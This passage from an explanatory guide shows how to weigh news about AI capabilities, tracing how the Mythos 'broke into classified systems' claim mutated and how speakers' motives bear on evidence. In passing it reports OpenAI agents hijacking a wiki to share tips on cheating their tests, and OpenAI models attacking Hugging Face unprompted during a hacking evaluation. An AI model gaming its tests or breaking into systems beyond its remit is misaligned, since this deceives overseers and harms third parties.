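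Samet's proposal had already partly answered these objections. He wanted to replace the pair of grades on each report with one probability, and to keep a running record of how often each source had been right, perhaps with separate figures for different subjects. People using the report would look at the probability, and people deciding which sources to rely on would look at the record. This seems better than either the pair of grades or a probability alone, if the evaluator also writes down the prior and a sentence about the source.

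### Rating a story about AI

For someone reading AI news, the main output should therefore be a probability that a specific claim is true. The letter and number are still useful as notes on how the reader reached it. In the invented F3 story from the previous section, an unnamed employee claims that an internal model finished a two-week research project without help. On Samet's evidence, two people could easily agree on the 3 but differ by 40 percentage points on how likely the story is to be true, and they would find this out only by writing down percentages.

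It is better still if three or more people rate the story and write down their answers before they talk. Suppose they give it 35%, 50% and 70%. The average, about 52%, is a reasonable first estimate, and the 35-point spread is a reason to compare their reasoning. The person at 70% may know that released models already finish similar projects. The person at 35% may think "without help" means that nobody even chose the topic. If so, they are rating different claims, and the group should agree on the wording and rate it again.

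Averaging won't correct an error that all three share, such as one from an exaggerated article they have all read, so at least one of them should look for the original source before answering. A full entry for the story might then read "52%, up from 40% before the story; F3; unnamed employee, unclear whether they saw the work". If the reporter later reveals that the employee ran the project, the group will know which part of the estimate to change.

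## Tracing a claim back to the people who saw the evidence

A claim about AI often passes through several people and outlets before it reaches the reader. This sequence, starting with the first observer, is its attribution chain. Writing out the chain shows where the claim could have changed and who could have known whether it was true.

### Writing down the links

A reader can start with the version she saw and work backwards, asking at each step where that person or outlet got the claim. For each link she writes down:

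1. who passed the claim on, and when
2. what that person could have observed, such as the test, its logs, a briefing, a conversation or an article
3. the exact words
4. what the person added or left out compared with the previous link

The second item is easy to skip because a job title can seem to answer it. The exact words matter because a summary would add the reader's own paraphrase as another link in the chain.

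The reader will have to infer some links in the chain. If the head of an agency didn't run the test himself, somebody must have told him about it, even if no article mentions that person. It is best to list the missing person with a question mark, because otherwise the chain looks shorter than it is.

The reader then grades each link by how well placed the person was to know and how accurately they tend to pass things on. She can ignore any link that a recording or document lets her bypass. If there is a video of a speech, the reliability of the newspapers that quoted it no longer matters. This usually leaves only a few links that she has to take on trust.

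Suppose three such links remain, and each person has an 80% chance of passing on the claim with its meaning intact. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three preserve the meaning is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A garbled claim could still be true, but the report would be weak evidence for it. Errors in real chains may not be independent, since one ambiguous word can mislead everyone who hears it later.

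### From the test to the hearing

Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The claim had passed through at least two people before the public heard it, first General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, and then Warner.

Of the people in the chain, probably only the testers saw the evidence directly. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together under Project Glasswing, the company's program that gives selected organizations early access to Mythos. Two sources had said in April that the NSA was using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so its staff may already have known it well. But Straight Arrow noted that the agency has not said what it found in the tests.

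Rudd probably heard the results from his staff, though it isn't public who briefed him or what they said. It is also unclear how well he would have understood a technical result. *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026), a blog post by The CyberSec Guru about the story's sourcing, describes him as a career special-operations officer confirmed in March. Several senators had opposed him because he lacked direct experience of signals intelligence and cyber operations. He could presumably tell that a result was important, but he might have missed the difference between finding a way into a system and entering it.

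Warner heard the claim from Rudd in private. Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so Rudd, as head of the NSA, would plausibly brief him, but there is no public record of the conversation.

The next link is what Warner said on June 11 at *AI and the American Dream* (2026), an open Senate Banking Committee hearing with witnesses from a technology trade association and three policy institutes. Rudd was not a witness, so he could not correct Warner on the spot.

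Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, another blog post, quotes Warner's remark at length. Warner said "thank God it was Anthropic", repeated what the head of the NSA "came and said", and argued against relying on "a less ethical CEO" and "plain voluntary testing alone". The quotation has a gap in the middle, but readers can check it against the video that PBS posted with Huamani's *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (2026).

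In July, Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) announced a bill to require testing before companies deploy the most advanced models. Warner was using the break-in as an example to argue for mandatory testing, so he had a reason to choose a striking version of the story.

Even a perfect transcript wouldn't show whether "broke into" was Rudd's phrase or Warner's summary of what Rudd said. A tester might find a flaw in a system, write code to exploit it, and then use that code to get in. "Broke into" implies all three steps, but someone without a technical background could easily use it to describe only the first.

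### From the hearing to "NSA confirms"

*The Economist* printed the line on June 14, in an article about the government's ban on foreign access to Anthropic's latest models. The article named both men, reporting that Warner had said Rudd "had told him" about the break-in. A forum commenter, mrandish, quoted the sentence and objected that the last two people in this "telephone game" were a senator and a general rather than security experts.

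About a week later, social media users rewrote the line as "BREAKING: NSA confirms", leaving out Warner and presenting a private remark as an official statement. To someone who saw only their posts, the source seemed to be the agency that had run the test, although no new information had come out.

On June 21, the news app Inshorts published Mishra's *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours* (2026). The headline left out "almost" and replaced "our classified systems", which could belong to any part of the US government, with the NSA's systems. Mishra was summarizing a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT. That report was about a quotation in *The Economist*, in which Warner recounted what Rudd had told him.

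The quotation itself stayed intact through all of this. Mishra's summary reproduces it word for word, including "almost", directly below the headline that contradicts it. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) and the Associated Press also quoted Warner accurately. Most of the errors in other accounts were in the headlines, attributions and explanations around the quotation, where writers used their own words, so those are the parts to check first.

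### How the corrections went wrong

In his June 21 post, *The Economist*'s Shashank Joshi warned against a literal reading and said he should have included caveats. He added that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". "Surely" suggests that he was inferring this, and he did not claim to know how the test had worked.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* presented his inference as a description of the test. It reported that Joshi had clarified that the breach happened in an authorized red-team exercise, in which Mythos worked with "other defensive tools" in a simulated environment. A red team is a group of authorized testers who attack an organization's systems to find weaknesses. Joshi's post, as Straight Arrow quoted it, did not mention a red team, defensive tools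 or a simulation.

Tom's Hardware also dated the test June 11, which was the date of the hearing. The government imposed its ban on June 12, so the wrong date made the test look like the likely reason for it. it-daily's *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate* (2026) made the same mistake and credited *The Economist* with the account of the test, but The CyberSec Guru had already pointed out that the red-team detail was not in *The Economist*'s article.

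IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* added "during authorised testing" to its account of what Rudd had said. It also reported that Joshi complained that the line had lost its context as it spread, but in the post that Straight Arrow quoted, Joshi blamed himself for leaving out the caveats. Straight Arrow cited the *International Business Times* as its source for saying the test was internal.

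Even the two blogs that traced the claim made mistakes of this kind. Both said Rudd had testified, although he wasn't a witness at the hearing. Virtual Uncle added, without giving a source, that the NSA had probably used replicas of its classified networks. The CyberSec Guru wrote that, according to Axios, the NSA was using Mythos mainly to scan its own systems for weaknesses. But Axios had reported that it was unclear how the NSA was using the model, and that other organizations were mainly using it to scan their own systems.

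Other reporting supported some of the added details. On June 23, the Associated Press quoted its unnamed official describing a testing exercise. The next day, Defense One reported that Joshi had posted again, saying a US official had told him that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was part of a red-team effort to test internal networks. Tom's Hardware was therefore probably right about the red team, but neither of Joshi's posts, as other outlets reported them, supports the details about "defensive" tools or the simulation.

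The official who spoke to the Associated Press said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them "within that time". This leaves open the possibility that the model exploited the flaws later, or that human testers did, so shortening the statement to "Mythos didn't break in" would misreport it. Reuters relayed the Associated Press story more carefully, keeping the words "within that time" and mentioning every link, including the unidentified official, so that readers could reconstruct the chain.

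The kind of systems tested is still not public. "Internal networks" could mean live systems or isolated copies, and neither official has said on the record how many systems the testers tried or which agencies owned them. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell what "almost all" was a share of.

### How much retelling changes a claim

Researchers have measured this kind of distortion in other fields. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Petroc Sumner and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. A third of the press releases made stronger causal claims than the papers did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. For claims about humans based on animal research, the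 figures were 86% and 10%.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. But reporters often work from press releases, so the releases are the most likely cause of much of it. If so, much of the distortion happens before any journalist is involved, when people close to the evidence first describe it to outsiders. In the Mythos case too, the most important change may have happened between the testers and Warner's speech.

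Experiments on serial reproduction isolate the effect of retelling. One person reads a text and retells it, the next person gets only that version, and so on. Frederic Bartlett, a British psychologist, described early experiments of this kind in *Remembering* in 1932. Stories became shorter, and people dropped unfamiliar details or replaced them with familiar ones, so that a canoe might become a boat. Someone retelling a claim about AI might likewise replace "red-team exercise", a phrase most people don't know, with "hack".

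In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier passed information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial chemical along chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate as people passed them on, and the messages in different chains became less alike. People also changed the message to fit what they already believed about the risk, and the altered message influenced the next person's judgment.

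In *Bad News Has Wings* (2018), Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills found that balanced information became more negative the more often people passed it on, especially for topics people dread. They showed the original text to some participants partway along the chain, but that didn't reduce the bias.

Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news outlets, told Straight Arrow that corrections rarely travel as far as the original claim. Jagiello and Hills' result suggests that even people who see the original information may keep passing along the alarming version.

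Participants in these experiments had to retell the message in their own words, whereas journalists can copy a quotation or link to it. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much a quotation changes in the news, but they may be a fair guide to how the surrounding text changes.

### What "people familiar with the matter" means

Both officials who qualified Warner's account were anonymous. The Defense One story also relied on "two people familiar with the matter" for its main news, that parts of the NSA had lost access to the newest version of Mythos. From this phrase, a reader can infer that a reporter communicated with two people and believed they knew something about the subject. They might have attended a meeting, read a memo or heard about the decision from a colleague. The phrase also omits their motives and whether both learned the news from the same source.

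A story with two sources may have only one source for some of its facts. One of Defense One's sources said that some analysts had heard on Friday that they would lose access, and the other said that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions. As far as readers can tell, each of these details has only one source.

News agencies' own rules provide some of the missing information about anonymous sources. The Associated Press's *News Values and Principles* allows reporters to use them only for information that is vital to the story and unavailable otherwise, and not for opinion or speculation. The source must be reliable and well placed to know, and a news manager must know who the source is and approve the material. The agency normally wants more than one source, but rarely makes an exception for an authoritative person who provides very detailed information. Reporters must also explain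 why the source wanted anonymity and describe the person more fully than "a source".

When the Associated Press quotes "a US official", readers can be fairly confident that the person exists, works for the government and seemed well informed to an editor. That is a large advantage over an anonymous post on social media. But the June 23 story cites only one official for the test, without naming the official's agency or role. The only reason given for the anonymity is that the official wanted "to discuss the matter". The official might have watched the test or read a summary prepared for the press.

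Reuters' *Handbook of Journalism* distinguishes between kinds of unnamed source and reserves "authoritative source" for someone with real authority on the issue in question. A foreign minister qualifies on foreign policy but not necessarily on finance. By the same reasoning, the head of the NSA is authoritative on what his agency plans to do with Mythos, but not necessarily on what the model did in a test.

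The most useful descriptions of a source show how that person knows. "A person who took part in the test" is better than "a person who has read the results", which is better than "a person briefed on the results". "A person familiar with the matter" could be any of these. Reporters often have a good reason to be vague. Only a few people may have taken part in a classified test, so a precise description could identify one of them. Readers should therefore treat the vague phrase as missing information and grade the source F rather than D or E.

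### Grades for the Mythos chain

These letters describe how far an outside reader could rely on each link for the part of the story it passed on:

| Link | What they could have observed | What they changed or left unclear | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | The test itself | Gave no public account | F |
| Rudd | Probably a briefing by his staff | Exact words unknown | F |
| Warner | A private conversation with Rudd | Gave no test conditions, and may have misunderstood Rudd | C |
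| *The Economist* | A public hearing | Quoted Warner accurately but without caveats | B |
| "NSA confirms" posts | The article, or other posts | Removed Warner and invented a confirmation | E |
| Official quoted on June 23 | Unknown | Left open whether Mythos exploited the flaws | F |
| Official who spoke to Joshi | Unknown | Did not publicly explain what Rudd had meant | F |

The testers know more than anyone else in the chain, but they get an F because outsiders have nothing from them to judge. Rudd's F applies only to technical results. Warner gets a C. He had access to Rudd and a serious reason to listen carefully, but he was making a political argument and probably speaking from memory.

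Each claim gets its own number. The claim that Warner made the statement gets a 1 because there is a recording. The claim that Mythos quickly found weaknesses in sensitive government systems during an authorized test gets a 2. Warner and the official quoted on June 23 both support it, but they may have learned of it from the same people, and the two anonymous officials could be the same person.

The literal claim that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours gets a 4, because an official has said that Warner misunderstood Rudd and the account given to the Associated Press describes something weaker. A 5 would be too harsh, because neither official is on record saying the model failed to get in. A short public summary from the testers could settle much of this if it covered whether the systems were live, how many they tried, and whether Mythos exploited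 the flaws itself.

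## What different speakers gain by exaggerating or playing down

Like Warner, most people who talk about unreleased AI models have some stake in how capable the public thinks those models are. A speaker's motive matters because it affects how likely they would be to make the same claim if it were false.

### How motive changes the arithmetic

Suppose a company announces a breakthrough 90% of the time when it has one and 60% of the time when it doesn't, because its press office can usually make ordinary progress sound like a breakthrough. The likelihood ratio of an announcement is then only 1.5 (90/60), so a reader who thought a breakthrough was 20% likely should raise that estimate to about 27%.

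If the same company says it has no breakthrough, the reader learns more. It would say so 10% of the time if it had one and 40% of the time if it didn't, so the denial is 4 to 1 evidence against a breakthrough. The reader's estimated probability of a breakthrough should fall from 20% to about 6%.

A company that fears regulators may lean the other way. Suppose it admits to a dangerous capability 30% of the time when its model has one, and mistakenly reports one 2% of the time when the model doesn't. Its admissions have a likelihood ratio of 15, while its denials mean little. For a reader who starts at 20%, the two companies compare like this:

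| Company | Says yes if true | Says yes if false | Reader's estimate after a yes | Reader's estimate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager to announce | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Reluctant to admit | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |

A company's claims are much more informative when they go against its usual leaning, so the note next to a source's letter grade should include the direction in which the source usually leans, as in "C, tends to overstate".

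The rates in the table are invented, and readers seldom know the real ones. Readers can still ask how surprised they would be to hear the same words if the claim were false. They would usually not be surprised at all to hear a startup that needs money call an unremarkable model revolutionary.

### Companies

AI companies need investors, customers and staff, all of whom prefer a company that seems to be ahead. On June 1, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) put its value at $965 billion at the time. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October, after investors reacted coolly to its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026. That figure comes from Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who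 took over Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, in August. That same month, the research firm SemiAnalysis declared Google DeepMind's Gemini models finished, and several of the lab's best-known researchers left after a summer reorganization. News of rapid progress would help Kavukcuoglu attract both investors and recruits.

Companies also have reasons to play down what their models can do. A dangerous capability may attract regulators and lawsuits, and an impressive result shows competitors what is possible. The statistics that Chan criticized in OpenAI's bioweapons test made GPT-4 look safer.

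An AI company usually wants people to think that its models are very good at useful work and that it has them under control. It is therefore likely to exaggerate what the models can do and play down failures of control, sometimes in the same press release.

### Officials, legislators, employees, rivals and reporters

A security official who describes an alarming capability strengthens the case for a larger budget, more authority or earlier access to new models. But officials may also play a capability down to prevent panic or to avoid revealing weaknesses in their own networks. The unnamed official who assured reporters in December that the world was not ending had reason to sound calm whether or not the cryptography was secure.

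Legislators can use alarming incidents to argue for their bills. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked another company, Representative Greg Casar called the news "extremely alarming" and demanded mandatory independent testing (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). A legislator who opposes regulation, or who wants a data center in her district, has reason to make the same event sound minor. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in hearings, including exaggerations.

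Employees have reason to exaggerate because they often own shares in the company they describe, and many want to think their work is historic. Those who want their employer to slow down have reason to make its models sound dangerous. Loyalty, confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal give employees reason to play capabilities down. Former employees have less to fear, but they may want to justify leaving or now work for a competitor. Someone who risks her job to speak probably believes what she says, though she can still be wrong.

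Rivals gain if a competitor looks careless or its results look unimpressive. They can also gain by exaggerating a competitor's progress, since a lab that seems to be behind can ask its investors for more money. Fortune (2026) reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the rival startup Thinking Machines, called on OpenAI to release a detailed transcript of the July hack. His motive hardly matters in this case, because a transcript would be equally useful whoever asked for it.

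Independent critics also have a stake, because their reputations, and sometimes their funding, depend on AI being either dangerous or overhyped. Anyone who has publicly taken either position will tend to read new reports as support for it.

Reporters have a reason to exaggerate because they want exclusives and readers, but they also fear printing something false or looking gullible. Time pressure may matter more than either. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that AI companies' storytelling works because journalists on deadline have to be fast. An article written in an hour tends to reflect the company's motives, even if the reporter has no motive to exaggerate or play down the claim.

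### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed such statements in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their best-known example, only the speaker knows the true value of a number, and every value is equally likely. The number could be the quality of a company's new model on a scale from 0 to 100. The listener wants to estimate it as accurately as possible, while the company wants the estimate to be *b* points too high.

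The listener can't rely on exact figures in this situation. If *b* is 10 and the listener believed whatever the company said, a company whose model deserved a 50 would say 60. The listener would learn to subtract 10, and the company would then say 70.

Vague statements can convey some information even when a company wants to exaggerate. With a bias of 10 points, the most informative arrangement uses two words, "low" for models below 30 and "high" for the rest. A listener who hears "low" estimates 15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "high" estimates 65. A company whose model deserves a 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference between the words. Companies with weaker models prefer "low" because "high" would overshoot too far, and companies with stronger models prefer "high". No company has a reason to lie, but the listener learns only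 which range the model is in.

The number of usable categories is at most the largest whole number *N* for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 100

A bias of 1 point allows seven categories, and a bias of 25 points or more leaves only one, so nothing the company says is informative. Words like "breakthrough" may be vague for this reason. A sensible reader will treat such words from a biased source as covering a wide range.

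A company that cared only about impressing investors would always describe its AI's capabilities as high, and investors would learn nothing from it. Regulators can make a company's claims more informative by giving it a reason not to be overestimated. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a speaker whom neither audience would believe in private can sometimes be credible in public, because an exaggeration that helps with one audience hurts with the other. All else equal, a claim that a company makes in front of both investors and regulators deserves more weight than one from a private pitch.

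### Anthropic's filing and its estimate

Exaggerating is riskier for a company when a false statement can lead to a lawsuit. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). US securities law forbids companies from misleading investors. The rules are strictest for a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Investors who buy those shares can sue over a materially false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

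In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The law on misleading investors can apply to a blog post too, but the plaintiff would normally have to prove intent or recklessness, which is hard when a claim depends on what it means to "lead" work. There should be a record of who wrote more than 90% of the code, but nobody outside the company can repeat the ratings. A reader might give Anthropic a B for the code figure and a C for the 26% estimate.

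The growth in the second figure may be more dependable than its level. If the models consistently overestimated Claude's contribution by a factor of two, the true figures would be 13% and less than half a percent, and the growth would be just as fast. But if they overestimated it more in August than in February, the true growth would be slower.

Legal exposure makes a company much more careful about its exact words than about what readers infer from them. For example, it could be true that Claude writes 90% of the code even if engineers make most of the important decisions. According to TokenFeed, Anthropic acknowledged in a June essay that an eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In an internal survey, 130 employees put the gain at fourfold, and the company thought the real number was somewhat lower.

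Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. This is probably right, but it means outsiders have to get the evidence from the organizations with the most at stake.

### DeepMind's report and its chief's interview

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. On November 29, Kavukcuoglu attributed the lab's recent leap in capabilities and its faster releases to self-improvement, the use of AI systems to improve AI systems.

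A denial from a company that wants to impress investors is normally strong evidence, as in the example of the company with no breakthrough. The denial in Google's safety report is weaker evidence because the company also had some reason to find no acceleration. Under its own safety policy, a finding that AI had greatly accelerated its research could require stricter security, and it might worry regulators. The word "significant" also left Google room for judgment.

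AI wrote over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement of self-improvement in the interview, and he spoke a month after Alphabet's shares fell. He also told Morris that there had been no sudden change, and that investments the lab chose six or seven months earlier were gradually producing results.

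The two statements don't directly conflict. AI can help with many parts of the work without making the whole process much faster, for instance if researchers still have to wait for large training runs to finish. The lab may also have changed between October and late November.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI had significantly accelerated DeepMind's research as a whole. She might guess that the lab would publish its October finding 90% of the time if there were no such acceleration and 50% of the time if there were. Her estimate then falls to about 36%. If she thinks Kavukcuoglu would credit self-improvement 80% of the time if it were a major factor and 60% of the time if it weren't, the interview raises her estimate to about 43%. Other reasonable guesses would give a different result, but she shouldn't disregard the report just because the interview is newer.

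### When silence is informative

Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyzes a seller who can prove how good a product is or say nothing, but can't lie. Suppose companies' scores on a test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders assume that a company that stays silent has an average score of 50. Every company above 50 will then publish. Outsiders will realize that the silent companies average only 25, so those above 25 will publish too. This continues until every company except the worst has a reason to publish, and outsiders can infer that a silent company scored very badly.

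The argument requires that publishing is easy, that outsiders can check the result and know the company has it, and that they are skeptical. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratory experiments for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Senders often withheld poor results, and receivers weren't skeptical enough about undisclosed results.

Companies routinely run the standard tests and can easily publish the scores, so a missing score is a bad sign. Chan wondered whether OpenAI had left four tests out of its GPT-4o announcement because the model did worse on them than its competitor. The FBI's refusal to comment on whether OpenAI had told federal authorities about the July hack was about as uninformative as the NSA's refusal to comment on Mythos.

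In a September incident, OpenAI's agents hijacked a wiki and used it as a message board for sharing tips on how to cheat on their tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not say in its statement when it learned of this. The company presumably knew the date and could easily have included it, so the date was probably embarrassing. But lawyers might have advised silence whatever the date was, so the omission is fairly weak evidence of that.

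OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. If so, readers can't infer much from the absence of a report. For example, the *New York Times* reported in 2024 that an intruder had broken into OpenAI's systems the year before and that executives had told the staff but not the public, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*.

### Statements against interest

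A statement against interest is one that harms the speaker if people believe it. US courts generally exclude secondhand testimony, but the Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for some such statements when the original speaker is unavailable. The reasoning is that people rarely expose themselves to a lawsuit or a prison sentence by saying something they believe to be false.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the hearsay exception for statements against interest to the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. A suspect who admits to carrying drugs and adds that they belonged to someone else gets no extra credibility for the second claim. The Court noted that mixing falsehood with truth is an effective way to lie. Readers can treat a company's confession the same way, giving extra credibility only to the parts that damage the company.

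It can be hard to tell whether a statement goes against the speaker's interests. A warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its power. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June essay said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. Rentier Digital's blog post *Anthropic Said AI Might Build Itself. Then Filed for IPO* pointed out that the essay came out three days after the confidential IPO filing and called the timing "the point".

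The timing suggests that Anthropic had investors in mind, or at least knew they would be reading. Still, telling business customers that the technology could escape control is an odd sales pitch, and a real pause would cost Anthropic a lot of money. A reasonable reader would give the warning no extra credibility as a statement against interest and judge the essay's figures separately.

### Did OpenAI understate or overstate the July hack?

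On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't yet know whose agent it was. On July 21, OpenAI said that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken in during a test of their hacking skills. Common Dreams quoted OpenAI's description of "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

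Timnit Gebru, who directs an AI research institute, told her followers that the announcement was a masterclass in marketing that underplayed how serious the matter was. She objected to OpenAI's calling the response a "partnership" when Hugging Face had caught OpenAI breaking in. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow that the announcement was publicity first and an apology second. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, thought it made both companies look too good because it let OpenAI show off a frightening capability and Hugging Face champion collaborative safety.

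OpenAI could have overstated its models' skill and understated its own carelessness in the same announcement, so it makes sense to judge the claims about each separately. The admission that its models broke in is very strong evidence that they did, because a company would almost never confess to this falsely. It is weaker evidence of OpenAI's candor, because Hugging Face had already publicized the break-in and reported it to law enforcement, and OpenAI may have expected investigators to find out that its models were responsible.

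OpenAI's admission of the Hugging Face hack doesn't make its description of its models' abilities more credible. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the incident highlighted how good the models were at cybersecurity, Fortune (2026) reported. The next week its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for the quick rollout of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Fortune (2026) also noted an important qualification from a technical report that OpenAI published in August, which was that in some runs the models had a far larger reasoning budget than the company's customers can get.

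Klingebiel objected to the idea that the models had "gone rogue", which he thought shifted the blame from the experimenters to the software. OpenAI's own account partly supports him. The models chose to attack Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, but OpenAI had told them to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" and had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks.

OpenAI's statement left out how long the company took to notice the attack. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had heard about it, Axios reported. A week after OpenAI's admission, Fortune ran the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI was still investigating and had promised more details, so its brevity in July was only weak evidence that it was hiding something. But it emphasized mainly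 its models' abilities and left out mainly its own failures.

### Motive does not refute a claim

A motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that a speaker exaggerated. OpenAI had a strong motive in July, but good independent evidence supported the central claim about its models' abilities. Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI wrote in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led the group to expect frontier models to be capable of this kind of attack. Barry was writing with hindsight, but Hugging Face had also described an attack by an autonomous agent before it knew that OpenAI was involved.

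A speaker's motive to exaggerate brings a claim's likelihood ratio closer to 1. The ratio falls below 1, making the claim evidence that it is false, only if the speaker would be more likely to make the claim if it were false than if it were true. That can happen when a boast is weaker than expected. If a company that always advertises its best score says only that its new model is "more pleasant to talk to", the scores are probably disappointing. Usually, a self-interested claim should leave the reader's estimate roughly unchanged or raise it slightly.

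Nearly everyone has some motive, so a reader who rejected every claim from an interested speaker would end up rejecting the claims he already disliked. The critics who called OpenAI's announcement marketing also had positions to defend, and neither side's motives prove its claims false.

A speaker's motive matters less when they provide more evidence that others can check. If OpenAI had published the full transcript that Schulman asked for, outsiders could have judged what the agents did and how much help they had, and would have had little need to guess what the company stood to gain.

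## Working out exactly what is being claimed

In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos that Anthropic announced. AISI had given the model ten attempts to take over a simulated company network. It succeeded three times, which no AI model had done before, and failed seven times. Computing covered the evaluation under the headline *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* presented the same evaluation as a sign that the model struggled with complex attacks.

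Both descriptions are defensible, because a claim like "it can attack a network" doesn't specify how often it succeeds, on what kind of network or with how much help. Even when an honest, well-placed source makes such a claim and every outlet relays it accurately, readers can interpret it differently.

### A checklist of test conditions

When Anthropic announced Mythos, an expert quoted by Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, accepted some of the results but complained that the conditions and the role of humans were unclear. A reader can check a report for eight conditions:

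1. the task the model had to complete
2. the target, such as a live system, a simulation or an old copy without its usual defenses
3. whether the model could read the target's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote
4. the model's tools, such as internet access or software for running and debugging programs
5. human help, including hints and people who threw out wrong answers
6. the number of attempts, and the time or computing power for each
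7. the measure of success
8. the comparison, such as an earlier model or a human expert with the same budget

The exact version of the model matters too, since companies often use one name for several.

Human help is easy to miss, even for people close to the work. In the first weeks after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally, people claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and, according to the model's system card, a technical report published in April, found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

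The number of attempts can change the meaning of a result completely. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, so "the model did it" and "the model nearly always fails" can both be true. Which claim matters depends on the use. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, but a hospital needs software that works nearly every time.

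Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, give a good example from Anthropic's own tests. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. That run was one of about a thousand, which together cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The researchers point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

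### "Found", "exploited" and "broke into"

Reports about AI and software flaws often depend on one of these three verbs, and each can describe very different results.

"Found" may mean only that a model flagged something suspicious. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo had three models, including Mythos 5.1, scan the same open-source software. The models reported 446 findings, but only 121 distinct potential flaws remained after Echo removed repeats, false positives and other reports that didn't matter. Only one of the 121 appeared in all three models' results, and 100 came from a single model. Readers can therefore infer little from a long list of findings about how many flaws a model missed.

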